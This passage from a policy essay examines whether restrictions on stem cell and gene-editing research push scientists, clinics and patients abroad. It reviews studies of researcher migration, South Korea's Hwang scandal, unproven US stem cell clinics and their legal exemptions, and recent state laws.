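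Much of the disagreement is about timing. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a slump in those years barely affects their total of 1,847. They mention an early lag, and Furman and colleagues found that the gap had largely closed by 2007. The two studies also counted different things. Furman and colleagues counted citations to 16 core papers, which each attracted about 32 a year, or some 500 a year in all. That is far more than the number of papers in the field at the time, so many of the citing papers must have been reviews or work on other cells. Their count therefore reflected interest in the early discoveries as well as experiments on human embryonic stem cells.

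Vakili and colleagues' test could also miss a real loss. The field was less than three years old when Bush announced his policy, so there was little history from which to estimate the share Americans would otherwise have had. Because the US had just opened up the field, that share might have been larger than usual. The two studies are compatible if the policy, or the uncertainty around it, set American research back for about three years before the country returned to roughly its normal position. The delay mattered most to scientists outside the richest universities, which a national average does not show.

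The US recovered partly through international collaboration. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had a foreign co-author. Between 2002 and 2010, American authors worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. Japan was one of the top two partner countries in other stem cell research and in RNA interference, but it ranked ninth in human embryonic stem cell research.

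### Why is there no leakage figure?

Both studies measured American research relative to research elsewhere, so neither can separate a loss at home from a gain abroad. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have published 100 papers without the policy, and output in RNA interference research did not change. If American output fell to 60 and foreign output stayed at 100, Furman and colleagues' measure would be 0.6 and leakage would be zero. If American output fell to 75 and foreign output rose to 125, the measure would again be 0.6, but leakage would be 25 ÷ 25, or 1. The shares that Vakili and colleagues calculated have the same limitation.

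Paper counts also don't measure the destruction of embryos, which is what opponents of this research object to. Most papers in the field involve no new destruction, because one stem cell line can supply hundreds of experiments. Laboratories may never publish anything about embryos they destroy without obtaining a line. Readers also can't always tell from a paper with American and Israeli authors where an embryo was destroyed, or whether that would have happened without the American policy.

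The most relevant evidence concerns derivation, the step that makes new lines and destroys embryos. Moon and Cho (2014) studied it separately in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. According to Vakili and colleagues' summary, American scientists' performance in derivation was about 6% lower than in the field as a whole. Permissive countries' share of derivation papers was 5.2% greater than their share of other papers in the field, and between 2002 and 2005 the difference was 17.8%. American scientists also collaborated with those countries disproportionately on derivation.

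We would expect this pattern if some derivation had moved abroad, but it still does not show how much leakage occurred. Derivation papers made up less than a tenth of the field, and the percentages again describe relative shares. The American policy may also have prompted new work abroad that involved no Americans. Dominique McMahon, who interviewed people in the field in China, India and Brazil for a doctoral thesis, heard in each country that American reluctance had made the field attractive to enter. If that led laboratories to destroy embryos they would otherwise have left alone, the destruction would count as leakage even though nobody had moved.

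Bush's policy may have pushed little research abroad and had little effect on the number of embryos destroyed, because so much research continued in the United States with private or state money. By his own standard the policy was not a complete failure, since he had promised only that federal money would not encourage the destruction.

### Funding limits and bans

The countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained fared very differently from the United States, producing 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, less than half their share of either comparison field. In most of these countries, legal restrictions applied regardless of who funded the research, so scientists could not avoid them by finding a donor or setting up a second laboratory. A scientist in Germany who wanted to derive a stem cell line had to go abroad, rather than find new funding as an American could. Funding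 limits moved research between funders, states and partners, while bans were associated with less domestic research.

It is uncertain how much of that difference the bans caused. Japan, Germany, France and Italy account for roughly 14 of the 17 percentage points between the constrained group's share of human embryonic stem cell papers and its share of other stem cell papers. Their rules varied widely, and Germany allowed research on imported lines. Vakili and colleagues classified countries by prevailing attitudes as well as law, and kept each country in the same group for the whole period even if it relaxed its rules. Countries with strict laws may also have had fewer scientists who wanted to do this work in the first place. Japan had another reason to favour alternatives to embryonic stem cells, because in 2006 a team in Kyoto discovered how to reprogramme ordinary mouse cells into a state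 much like that of embryonic stem cells, and did the same with human cells a year later.

The low share also doesn't show whether scientists in constrained countries chose other topics or followed the work abroad. Studies of scientists changing jobs can test more directly whether they moved. Permissive countries had a larger share of this field than of the comparison fields, but they might have expanded even without their neighbours' bans. A ban can therefore look effective in a country's own statistics even if the research moved abroad.

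### The federal position at the end of 2026

Barack Obama ended the 2001 restriction on 9 March 2009, and the NIH began to approve newer lines that December. Dickey-Wicker stayed in force, so laboratories still needed non-federal money to derive the lines. In August 2010 a federal judge briefly halted the funding, reasoning that research on the cells could not be separated from the destruction of the embryos they came from. An appeals court disagreed in 2011, which preserved the distinction Rabb had drawn in 1999 between deriving the cells and doing research on them.

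On 23 January 2026, the NIH paused the approval of new embryonic stem cell lines for federally funded research while it considered whether other kinds of cell could replace them (NIH, 2026). Scientists may still use federal money to study the 503 lines already approved, including more than 200 with mutations associated with disease. Bush's policy also limited federal money to existing lines, but only about 20 of those were usable. Scientists also have less reason to look for a way around the restriction now, because the NIH had approved no line since December 2023, and its spending on reprogrammed adult cells was rising while its support for embryonic ones had levelled off.

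Scientific societies nevertheless opposed the change. The ISSCR urged the NIH to keep investing in embryonic stem cell research, and FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, asked the agency to lift the pause, as Randolph (2026) reports in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*. The consultation closed on 24 April, and the pause still appears to be in place.

Dickey-Wicker remains in force only if Congress keeps including it in spending laws. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that at the start of December 2026 the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on the 11th, and that senators expected another to follow. Stopgap laws ordinarily carry forward the previous year's conditions. If Congress passed nothing, Dickey-Wicker would lapse along with the funding it restricts, so embryo research would gain no new federal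 money.

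## Do scientists move to countries with looser rules?

Following scientists from job to job tests relocation more directly than counting papers does. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024) did this in *Innovation and Interdependence* for more than 100,000 researchers in gene editing, the targeted alteration of an organism's DNA.

Their theory is that a scientific breakthrough encourages people to move to countries with looser rules if three conditions hold. The breakthrough must raise the rewards of getting ahead, in money or status. Rules must differ between countries. And researchers and companies must be free to move, which they are not if they depend on expensive fixed equipment or if a government restricts their travel, as the United States did with nuclear weapons scientists after the Second World War. If any of these conditions is missing, a country can have strict rules without losing many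 people.

Gene editing met all three conditions after 2012, when scientists introduced CRISPR, a technique that was more accurate and far cheaper than earlier methods. By 2019, designing a template for an edit cost $65 with CRISPR, compared with $1,000 with rival methods. National rules already varied widely, and the researchers could take jobs abroad.

CRISPR's sudden arrival also helps separate the effect of loose rules from other reasons scientists may move to the countries that have them, such as better universities or higher pay. If those attractions stayed much the same while CRISPR raised the value of working under loose rules, a change in the pattern of moves after 2012 would be evidence that the rules affect where scientists go.

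### How many gene-editing researchers moved?

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt collected about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering from 2002 to 2021 and used the authors' institutional addresses to see where each of them worked. They counted a move when an author's country changed from one paper to a later one. This gave them 262,377 employment records, 27% of which were moves between countries. They included only people who had published before CRISPR, so that newcomers to the field would not distort the comparison. They then counted the moves in each direction between each pair of countries in each year. In 2005, for example, twelve researchers moved from Japan to Britain and ten moved the other way.

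To measure strictness, they combined three published surveys of national rules into one score for each of 39 countries. The scores run from -2.1 for the loosest to 3.3 for the strictest. In simplified form, their model is:

moves from A to B in a year = a + b × (B's score - A's score) + c × (B's score - A's score, from 2012 onwards) + other factors

The other factors include national income, research spending, patents and the number of leading universities. The key number, c, measures how much the pull of looser rules changed once CRISPR existed. It was -0.025 in the simplest version and -0.034 in the versions with the other factors. So if country B was one point stricter than country A, about 0.03 fewer researchers a year moved from A to B than the earlier pattern would predict, or one fewer every 30 or 40 years.

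The effect is larger for a whole country because it adds up across 38 possible partners. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt estimate that Germany lost about 31 gene-editing researchers to countries with looser rules between 2012 and 2019, or about four a year from one of Europe's largest research systems. The estimate applies the model to a country three points stricter than its average partner (0.034 × 3 × 38 partners × 8 years). By the same calculation, Germany would also have missed about as many arrivals.

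As a check, they ran a similar analysis on researchers in mental health and eating disorders, who have no reason to care about gene-editing law. Moves in that field did not change significantly after 2012. This is somewhat reassuring, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one they found for gene editing, so the check can't rule out that both fields changed in the same way.

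They also found that in commercial work after 2012, each extra point of strictness was associated with about one fewer gene therapy trial a year in a country and about 180 fewer gene-editing patent applications. The patent result is statistically strong, but the trial result is marginal. Neither shows that work moved, because a company that drops a trial in Germany may not start one anywhere else. Researchers in strict countries may also have taken on more foreign co-authors, which would let them split the work without moving, but that estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

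### Is the effect real?

The evidence that rules caused these moves is fairly weak. The change after 2012 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the simplest version of the model, and is only barely significant in the other versions.

Before 2012, those other versions show a slight tendency to move towards stricter countries, of 0.038 researchers per point, though the margin of error includes zero. The later change of -0.034 reduces that tendency to almost zero. Read literally, these versions show that a slight preference for stricter countries disappeared, not that researchers began to favour looser ones. Only the simplest version shows a net flow towards looser rules after 2012.

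The scores also have limits. Each country has one score for the whole period, although some changed their rules during it. The surveys behind the scores mostly cover human embryos, heritable editing and gene therapy, but a search for papers on genetic engineering also finds people who edit wheat or bacteria. Many researchers in the sample therefore had little to gain from moving to a country with a looser score. Including them could hide a larger effect among the few who work on embryos. It is equally possible that something other than the rules drew people to the countries with looser rules.

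China may explain some of the apparent movement towards looser rules. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt count it as permissive, along with the United States and Ireland, and its science grew very quickly in these years. They adjust for income and research spending, which accounts for some of that growth, but not for a recruitment drive in one field. A surprisingly high share of the records are also moves between countries, and some of these are probably two people with the same name. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt removed the most common names, but a new author in Shanghai could still be mistaken for someone with the same name who used to work in Munich. As more Chinese scientists published, such errors would have looked like a drift towards looser rules.

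The direction of the result is still plausible, but its size is probably the more useful finding. Even this estimate, which may be too high, is only a handful of people a year for one of the strictest countries.

### Did American stem cell scientists leave?

American politicians worried about the same thing after George W. Bush limited federal funding in 2001. In *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Levine (2006) reports an autumn 2005 survey of people working on stem cells at American universities and non-profit institutes, which received 365 usable replies. A few months later he put similar questions to 1,029 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields.

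Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. State restrictions on the research seemed to raise stem cell scientists' stated likelihood of leaving by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, after allowing for age, tenure and the general tendency of people in those states to want to leave.

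But policy was rarely their main concern. When Levine asked which of eight factors would matter most in a decision to move, 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new institution. Only 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. Junior scientists most often chose the availability of tenure.

He also asked about job offers, and California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the results. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts in other fields to have received an offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had both foreign and domestic offers. California accounted for 34% of the offers to stem cell scientists of all ranks, but 11% of the offers to other researchers.

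A job offer shows an employer's interest but doesn't show that the scientist wants to move, and a new field with new money will produce many offers whatever the law says. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* makes a similar point and quotes Levine's own caution that there were too few foreign offers "to draw firm conclusions". Levine told Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that most scientists would rather stay in the country if they could. His later paper *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that permissive policy helps predict which countries stem cell scientists prefer, but that China's appeal to American scientists is largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora.

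A 2021 study used the addresses on papers from 1998 to 2008 to track where American life scientists worked. It grouped them by their exposure to the new rules, from those who never mentioned stem cells to those who wrote about stem cells and human embryos. Stem cell scientists were 15 to 33% more likely than other life scientists to be in a state that had declared its support for the research, but as far as the records show, few had moved there for that reason. When scientists who worked with human embryonic cells moved, they were no more likely than other scientists to choose a supportive state. Many had been in one from the start, and once there they tended to stay.

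Departures from the United States rose among the most exposed scientists in 2003, two years after Bush's announcement, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance and soon reversed. The clearest response was to California's Proposition 71 in 2004. Among exposed scientists outside California who changed cities, the share moving to California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%, the normal level for life scientists. Exposed scientists already in California also became less likely to leave.

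Moves abroad fell as moves to California rose, which suggests that the state took in some scientists who would otherwise have emigrated. This would help explain why so few left the country because of the American restriction. They could move to California without a visa and keep working under American law. Scientists don't have that option in a country like Germany, where the same rules apply everywhere. The study can't show how many scientists stayed put and changed topic, which may have been the most common response.

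### What happened in South Korea?

According to O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, South Korea became a leader in cloning in the late 1990s, with strong laboratories and permissive rules. In 2002, a company linked to a cult claimed to have implanted a cloned embryo in a Korean woman. A spokesperson said the company had nothing to fear from an investigation, because Korean law did not ban human cloning and the procedure had taken place abroad. The claim was a hoax, but it helped persuade the government to ban cloning human beings. Scientists could still clone embryos to obtain stem cells, and the government paid for much of this work.

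Hwang Woo-suk, the most celebrated of these scientists, announced in 2004 that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. When asked that year what he would do if the government banned the research, he named Singapore, China and perhaps Britain as alternatives and said of the licence he needed, "If they don't, we will move." He was using the threat to argue against regulation, although South Korea was then among the most permissive countries in the world.

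He never had to carry it out. In late 2005 it emerged that Hwang had fabricated his findings and coerced women in his laboratory into donating eggs. The government tightened the law and stopped egg donation for research, and its bioethics commission would not consider approving work on human embryonic stem cells for four years.

Some of the work then went abroad. A Korean team cloned human embryos in Los Angeles, using eggs from American donors. Other Korean scientists took part in an experiment in Oregon to repair a genetic fault in embryos. One laboratory worked regularly with researchers in Iran on embryos left over from fertility treatment there, and a Korean gene-editing company opened a base in Qatar. Scientists in Korea complained that the country was falling behind and lobbied for looser rules, and in 2019 the government relaxed the law on gene therapy research.

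O'Brien-Udry and Pratt call this an exodus of talent, but in most of their examples, scientists split the work between countries instead of moving. The Korean scientists, for instance, kept their posts and had the forbidden step done elsewhere. Counting scientists who change jobs, as O'Brien-Udry and Pratt did for gene editing, would miss nearly all of these arrangements.

The Los Angeles work is also an unusually clear case of leakage. Korea had restricted egg donation because of how Hwang obtained his eggs, and a Korean team then obtained eggs from women in another country. Those donors may have been better protected than the women in Hwang's laboratory, and if so, the number of donations overstates how much harm shifted abroad. Nobody has published the counts needed to calculate the leakage.

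### Who pays for a scandal abroad?

Hwang's fraud damaged support for cloning research both in Korea and abroad. To test whether scandals generally damage support in other countries, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt ran an experiment on 1,075 Americans in July 2020. Everyone read a short description of gene editing. Some then read an invented news story about scientists who had deleted genes linked to cancer from a group of babies, with unknown long-term effects. The story was modelled on the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Each of these readers was randomly assigned a version set in the United States, Britain or China.

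The participants then rated their agreement with four statements from 0 to 10. The table shows how far each version moved the average answer from that of people who had read no story.

| Setting of the scandal | The US government should fund gene-editing research | US patients should have access to gene-editing treatments | Most US scientists work safely and responsibly | US research needs stricter regulation |
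|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | -0.55 | -0.52 | -0.38 | No clear change |
| Britain | -0.64 | -0.37 (marginal) | No clear change | No clear change |
| China | -0.91 | -0.82 | -0.45 | No clear change |

A scandal abroad reduced support for funding American research at least as much as one at home. The Chinese version of the story had the largest effect, though the differences between foreign and domestic scandals may be due to chance. The Chinese version also lowered people's opinion of American scientists, who had no part in it.

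These are first reactions to an invented article, and they might fade within weeks. Real events provide some evidence too. After He's announcement, English-language Twitter posts about CRISPR became more negative in every country with enough posts to study. The damage can last for years. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, recalls that his death made the field mostly disappear for at least a decade.

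If scandals spread in this way, a country with loose rules keeps the benefits while other countries share the harm. Suppose its rules bring it 10 units of investment and talent but eventually lead to a scandal that does 4 units of harm to each of five countries, including itself. It ends up 6 units ahead, while the five countries together are 10 units worse off. Its government could foresee the scandal and still have no selfish reason to tighten the rules.

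This argument assumes that loose rules make scandals more likely, which O'Brien-Udry and Pratt do not directly test. They find that stricter countries have had fewer gene-editing papers retracted, but the link is weak after adjusting for how many papers each country publishes. Gelsinger died in a country with an established system for reviewing trials. Scandals can also burden scientists in the lax country, as when Korean scientists spent years under the rules that followed Hwang's fraud.

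The damage could spread in the same way with brain emulation. If a laboratory in a country that didn't require outside review before experiments ran thousands of copies of an emulated mouse in apparent distress, the public might turn against every emulation project, including those that had accepted such review. Teams subject to review would then have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to want other countries to require it.

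### Why a few movers can matter

On this evidence, few scientists move to escape a rule. Most have reasons to stay that outweigh their objections to the law, and those who can't do the work at home often find a partner abroad or choose another topic. The records give little support to the fears of a mass departure that scientists regularly raise when a legislature considers a restriction.

Counting the scientists who move can still understate a country's loss, because some take more with them than others. When the head of a laboratory leaves, students and junior researchers may follow. Levine notes that laboratory heads also draw others to an institution. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain. He cited political uncertainty, and had decided to go before Bush announced his policy. California lost a research programme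 when he left, though a dataset would record only one move.

For a gate meant to prevent suffering, the number of scientists who leave matters less than what they do afterwards. Suppose ten teams would each carry out 10 harmful emulation runs a year, and a gate stops all 100 runs in their home country. Nine teams turn to other work, and the tenth moves abroad. If it carries out the same 10 runs there, leakage is 0.1 and the gate has still prevented 90 runs. But if it finds cheap computing and no limits there and carries out 100 runs, leakage is 1 and the gate has not reduced the total, even though nine of the ten teams obeyed it. Such growth is harder in embryo research because every experiment needs more eggs or embryos, whereas software can be copied.

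The brain emulation field is small, so each departure matters more, but regulators could also realistically know every team able to emulate a mouse and notice when one leaves.

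## How did unproven stem cell clinics get around the rules?

Clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments have avoided rules both by asking customers to travel abroad and by labeling treatments in ways that let the clinics operate in their home country. Scientists, by contrast, rarely move abroad to escape a rule.

Few of these clinics use embryonic cells. A typical American clinic draws bone marrow or fat from a patient, separates out some of the cells and injects them into a sore joint or the bloodstream. Others buy products made from umbilical cords or other birth tissue. Turner (2021), in *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, found that 45% of the businesses sold bone marrow cells, 30% sold fat-derived cells and 24% sold umbilical cord products. About 85% offered to relieve pain. Thirty-seven advertised to adults with Alzheimer's disease, and 23 targeted children, for instance with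 treatments for autism or cerebral palsy. Only 56 published their prices, with a median of $4,000 and a maximum of $28,000. Most patients pay out of pocket.

A treatment is unproven if no well-designed controlled trial has shown that it is safe and works for the condition being treated. As Chan (2017) points out in *Current and emerging global themes in the bioethics of regenerative medicine*, the word covers everything from serious experimental medicine to snake oil. Most stem cell treatments are unproven in this sense. The main exception is bone marrow transplants, which doctors have long used for blood diseases. Some early studies of stem cells for arthritis pain have had encouraging results, but sore knees often improve by themselves, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the cells helped.

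### How many clinics are there?

Leigh Turner, a health policy scholar, and Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, made the first comprehensive count of American businesses marketing stem cell treatments directly to patients. They searched the web and, as of February 2016, had found 351 businesses at 570 locations (Turner and Knoepfler, 2016, *Selling Stem Cells in the USA*). They excluded companies known to have FDA permission to run a trial, although the FDA keeps that information private. Knoepfler (2016), in *New paper with Leigh Turner shows huge American stem cell clinic industry*, cautioned that some of the listed businesses were probably breaking no rule, such as those using largely unmodified bone marrow for orthopaedic problems.

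By the end of March 2021, Turner had found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics. He had repeated the web searches over five years and added map searches and automatic alerts for new companies. Better searching explains part of the fourfold increase, but the alerts also found many businesses announcing that they had just opened. Turner's 2021 count appears to be the latest systematic one. *Wyoming Lawmakers Move To Bypass FDA On Stem Cell Treatments* (Sonntag, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he still put the number of clinics in the thousands.

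### The same surgical procedure exception

American law treats most cell products as drugs or similar medical products, so a company must prove in trials that they work before selling them. Cells are exempt if the clinic alters them only minimally and uses them for the same basic function they had in the body. A separate exception covers anyone who removes cells or tissue from a patient and implants "such" cells or tissue in the same patient "during the same surgical procedure". Without it, a surgeon might need a drug licence to move a vein from a patient's leg to the heart.

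*The malignant niche* (Sipp, 2017) identifies Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company, as the first business known to have cited this exception in its advertising. The company took bone marrow cells from patients, multiplied them in a laboratory and injected them back. The FDA considered the cultured cells an unapproved drug and took the company to court. During the litigation, Regenerative Sciences introduced a same-day version of the treatment. The FDA won a permanent injunction against the cultured product in 2012, and an appeals court upheld it in 2014. The company moved the cultured treatment to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and kept selling the same-day version in Colorado.

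The company had made a real change by dropping the step the FDA objected to, but its same-day product no longer had to go through the trials that would have shown whether it worked. Other clinics noticed, and the exception became the defence the industry turned to first.

The exception applies less clearly to fat-derived cells, which clinics usually obtain by breaking down fat with an enzyme and spinning out a mixture of cells. In 2014 the FDA proposed guidance that would limit the exception to tissue that a clinic had only rinsed, cleaned, sized or shaped. The agency later sued two groups of clinics that sold fat-derived cells. Science 2.0's *US Stem Cell Clinic LLC Guilty Of Selling Adulterated Stem Cell Drug* (2019) reports that a court ruled in June 2019 that a Florida company had adulterated and misbranded a drug. An appeals court agreed in 2021. A judge in California ruled for the other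 group in 2022, but a second appeals court overturned that decision in September 2024. Both appeals courts held that the exception did not apply, because the clinics removed fat and then implanted cells extracted from it rather than the fat itself.

The FDA won, but only after clinics had relied on the exception for more than a decade. The case shows how much a short exemption can depend on a court's description of the activity. The exception seems to apply if the court describes the procedure as taking a patient's cells out and putting them back, but it does not apply if the court describes it as turning fat into a cell product.

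### An industry that could fight back

The FDA held hearings on its proposed guidance in 2016. By then, clinic representatives could bring patients with them to argue against federal oversight. The agency also received thousands of hostile comments online, many nearly identical, which Sipp takes as a sign of a coordinated campaign.

When the FDA finalised the guidance in 2017, it gave businesses a grace period to find out whether their products needed approval, during which it acted only against selected companies that posed risks to patients. Few businesses reportedly asked the agency for advice. Many new ones opened, perhaps because their owners realised that the FDA was unlikely to pursue them. Before the grace period ended in 2021, the agency sent 14 formal warnings and 24 milder letters, or about one letter for every 39 businesses in Turner's count. It also wrote to another 400 companies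 saying it had noticed their advertising. Most of the businesses Turner had identified were still selling stem cells after the grace period.

Enforcement remains slow. In the autumn of 2025, FDA inspectors visited an Arizona company that sold umbilical cord products. The FDA letter telling the company that these products were unapproved drugs, *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), is dated 14 August 2026, eight months after the inspection ended.

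Some clinic owners also set up professional societies with their own standards of evidence. *The pluralization of the international* (Rosemann and Chaisinthop, 2016) studied three such societies, based in China, India and the United States. The neurosurgeon Hongyun Huang, who founded the Chinese society, had treated several thousand patients from more than 80 countries. He argued that for many patients with degenerative nerve diseases, comparing their condition before and after treatment was better than a randomised trial. This standard is much easier to meet because it cannot separate the effect of the cells from a placebo effect or the natural ups and downs of a disease.

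Birch's comparison with chicken farming fits this history well. A rule that would have affected a handful of companies in the early 2000s affected hundreds by 2016, along with patients who believed the government was taking away their treatment.

### Moving the patient

Some of the first companies to sell unproven stem cell treatments were in the United States and western Europe. After the authorities closed several of them and prosecuted their owners, a second wave opened, often in poorer countries with vague or poorly enforced rules. They charged tens of thousands of dollars for a course of treatment, and some offered to treat more than 100 conditions. Patients from richer countries travelled to them, a practice known as stem cell tourism. In the usual story, as Turner described it, an American decides to go to Mexico, India, China or Ukraine (MinnPost, 2016).

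The Cayman Islands branch of Regenerative Sciences is a well-documented example of this route. The injunction stopped the company from selling cultured cells in the United States, but American patients could still fly to the Caribbean for them. Moving a treatment abroad is easier than moving a research programme because the company can keep its headquarters, marketing and most of its staff at home. If the branch treated as many Americans as the Colorado clinic would have, leakage was 1, but the true figure is unknown without patient numbers.

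India has become a destination for unproven stem cell therapies despite its strict written rules. *The Indian regulatory framework and the surge of unproven stem cell therapies* (Vaishnav, 2025) reports that bone marrow transplantation is the only stem cell therapy India recognises, and that doctors may offer others only in clinical trials. But the detailed national guidelines on stem cell research have no legal force. The national drug regulator approves trials and new drugs, but it cannot direct the independent state agencies that control manufacture and distribution. In March 2024 the government dissolved the specialist committees that the guidelines relied on, because they had proved hard to run.

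The Indian authorities have since become stricter. On 30 January 2026 the Supreme Court held that clinics and doctors who ignore the rules must face consequences, including findings of professional misconduct and loss of a clinic's registration. In September the government issued an advisory reminding states of this ruling and restating that doctors may give stem cells for autism only in approved trials, as IANS's *Govt issues advisory to regulate stem cell therapy* (2026) reports. The government sent the advisory only to the states and territories that have adopted the national law on clinics, and it still depends on local officials to act.

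China's health commission issued a similar warning in July 2026. It said that nobody may use experimental stem cell products on patients outside research or charge for them, according to Legal Daily's *干细胞治疗必须由具备资质的专业医疗机构开展* (2026). It reminded beauty salons and wellness centres that they may not treat patients at all.

Americans now have less need to travel abroad for unproven stem cell products. Studies of online advertising have found more facilities selling them in the United States than in any other country.

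### What injuries are known?

Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) lists bacterial infections, permanent vision loss and strokes among the harms to patients of American clinics. In one of the best-documented cases, three elderly women lost much of their sight after a Florida clinic injected fat-derived cells into both of their eyes (Kuriyan et al., 2017, cited by Turner). Treating both eyes at once was especially reckless, since a doctor testing an uncertain treatment would normally treat only one eye in case it went wrong.

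These reports show that the treatments can do serious harm, but not how often. Knoepfler estimated in 2016 that tens of thousands of Americans a year might be receiving the treatments, and no one has to keep a register of what happens to these patients. The FDA believes that clinics and patients underreport injuries. Patients can also lose money on a treatment that does nothing, or put off one that works, and neither harm would appear in a medical case report.

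### How Japan's rules became an American argument

Japan deliberately changed its rules so that treatments could reach patients faster. Under one law passed in 2013, a company can sell a regenerative product after small studies that suggest it is safe and likely to work. The company then has up to seven years to collect fuller evidence from paying patients. Another law passed that year covers treatments that clinics offer themselves. For all but the riskiest of these, a clinic sends its plan to the health ministry, which does not evaluate it further.

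Japan's government wanted to attract investment, and it succeeded in at least one case. A British company, Cell Therapy Ltd, announced that it would work with a Japanese partner, and its chief executive said the faster approval route had made Japan a strategic priority. Chan worries that Japanese patients and insurers would bear the costs of the research while the company profited worldwide. HeartSheet, a sheet of muscle cells for failing hearts, was the first product to win conditional approval, and Japan's public health insurance soon covered it. In 2024, about nine years after the conditional approval, a government panel refused it full approval because the later evidence had not shown that it worked.

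American reformers had cited Japan long before that result was known. In 2016, supporters of the REGROW bill argued for letting companies sell some cell therapies earlier, partly to keep pace with countries such as Japan. The bill failed. Later that year, Congress did create a faster review for promising regenerative treatments, but companies still need scientific evidence to qualify for it. American ideas may also have influenced Japan. Sipp notes that Japan's conditional approval partly mirrored proposals in an American book to let patients buy medicines after the first phase of trials.

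A looser rule abroad can weaken a stricter one at home before any company has moved, because opponents of the stricter rule can cite it as an example. The concept of leakage does not cover this effect.

### Can American states permit what the FDA forbids?

Several states have gone further than Congress. In 2012 the Texas medical board allowed doctors to offer experimental cell treatments with only the approval of an institutional review board. The Texas legislature passed its own law in 2017, and other states have followed.

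| State | Year | Which unapproved treatments does the law allow? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2017 | Adult stem cells for serious chronic disease or terminal illness |
| Utah | 2024 | Placental stem cells, from providers whose work includes stem cell therapy |
| Florida | 2025 | Stem cells for orthopaedic conditions, wounds or pain |
| Wyoming | 2026 | A patient's own mesenchymal stem cells, a type found in fat and bone marrow |
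| Tennessee | 2026 | Stem cell and other regenerative therapies within a physician's field of practice |

Utah's law permits placenta cell therapy, but its official description mentions only a duty to give patients information, as Verter (2024) points out in *Utah attempts to legalize placenta cell therapy*. The Utah Legislature's *Placental Tissue Amendments* (2026) added a duty for suppliers to give notice.

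Florida's law passed both chambers unanimously. According to the summary in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 1768* (2025), doctors must tell patients that the FDA has not approved the treatment, and their advertisements must include a notice saying so in type as large as the largest used. The cells must come from accredited facilities registered with the FDA. These conditions may reduce infections and deception, but a well-run facility can still supply cells that don't help a patient with a bad back.

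Tennessee's law took effect on 26 May 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). *Tennessee Passes Landmark Stem Cell Bill*, an article on the website of Williamson Chamber, the local chamber of commerce, credits the chief executive of a stem cell company with turning a narrow bill about incurable diseases into a much broader one. The article promotes the company, which has an interest in exaggerating his influence, but it is unusually open about the industry's role.

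Wyoming's *Stem Cell Freedom Act* came into force on 1 July 2026 (Wyoming Legislative Service Office, 2026). Its sponsor, the state senator and veterinarian Eric Barlow, argued that "a cell from your body is not a drug used in your body". The bill expressly covers culturing patients' own cells (Wyoming Legislature, 2026). The state has therefore permitted a treatment very like the one that a federal court banned in 2012, when it ruled against Regenerative Sciences.

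Federal law overrides state law, so a clinic that follows these statutes can still be breaking federal drug law. Knoepfler makes this point in *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation* (2026), on his blog The Niche. But a state can remove its own penalties. In Wyoming, for example, the medical board may no longer discipline a doctor solely for giving stem cells in line with medical standards of care. That leaves enforcement largely to the FDA, which has never had the capacity to pursue most clinics and may now lack the will. Knoepfler notes that the federal government has long tolerated state-legal cannabis, and that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has had an unproven stem cell procedure.

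Wyoming also requires a review board to review the terms of patient consent. Knoepfler warns that some boards are willing to approve ethically or legally questionable clinic practices. If a clinic can choose its own board, it can find a lenient one without leaving the state. A review requirement for brain emulation would have the same weakness if laboratories could choose their own panels.

### Should patients be free to choose?

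Defenders of the clinics argue that approval is too slow for people who are already ill. Beth Blackwell, who has had multiple sclerosis for nearly 20 years, told Wyoming's legislators that ordinary medication did not work for her and that she wanted to make her own decisions. Chan does not defend the clinics themselves, but she thinks critics are wrong to treat all their patients as dupes, because some understand that a treatment is a gamble and prefer it to doing nothing. She adds that conventional trials are poorly suited to cell therapies, because the cells vary, the techniques keep changing and rare diseases provide few participants. Industry has also been reluctant to pay for large trials, so a promising treatment can stall before a trial begins.

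The usual reply is that patients need good information to choose well. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, told Sonntag that stem cells can mutate and cause cancer, and that the FDA's trials would show patients the danger and whether they were getting what they paid for. When clinics never collect or publish results, new patients can't learn from what happened to earlier ones. These clinics may also draw away people who could have joined a proper trial, which slows approval further.

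The defenders have a good case when a patient is dying, has run out of options and understands the odds. Their case is much weaker for knee pain, where other treatments exist and a trial can easily find volunteers. Yet pain and orthopaedic problems are the industry's main business and the explicit subject of Florida's law. Chan suggests a reasonable minimum, which is to have little tolerance for any clinic that gives unproven treatments without a clear process for collecting and reporting the results. That would let some patients take the risk while making sure others learned from the results.

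### How clinics differ from laboratories

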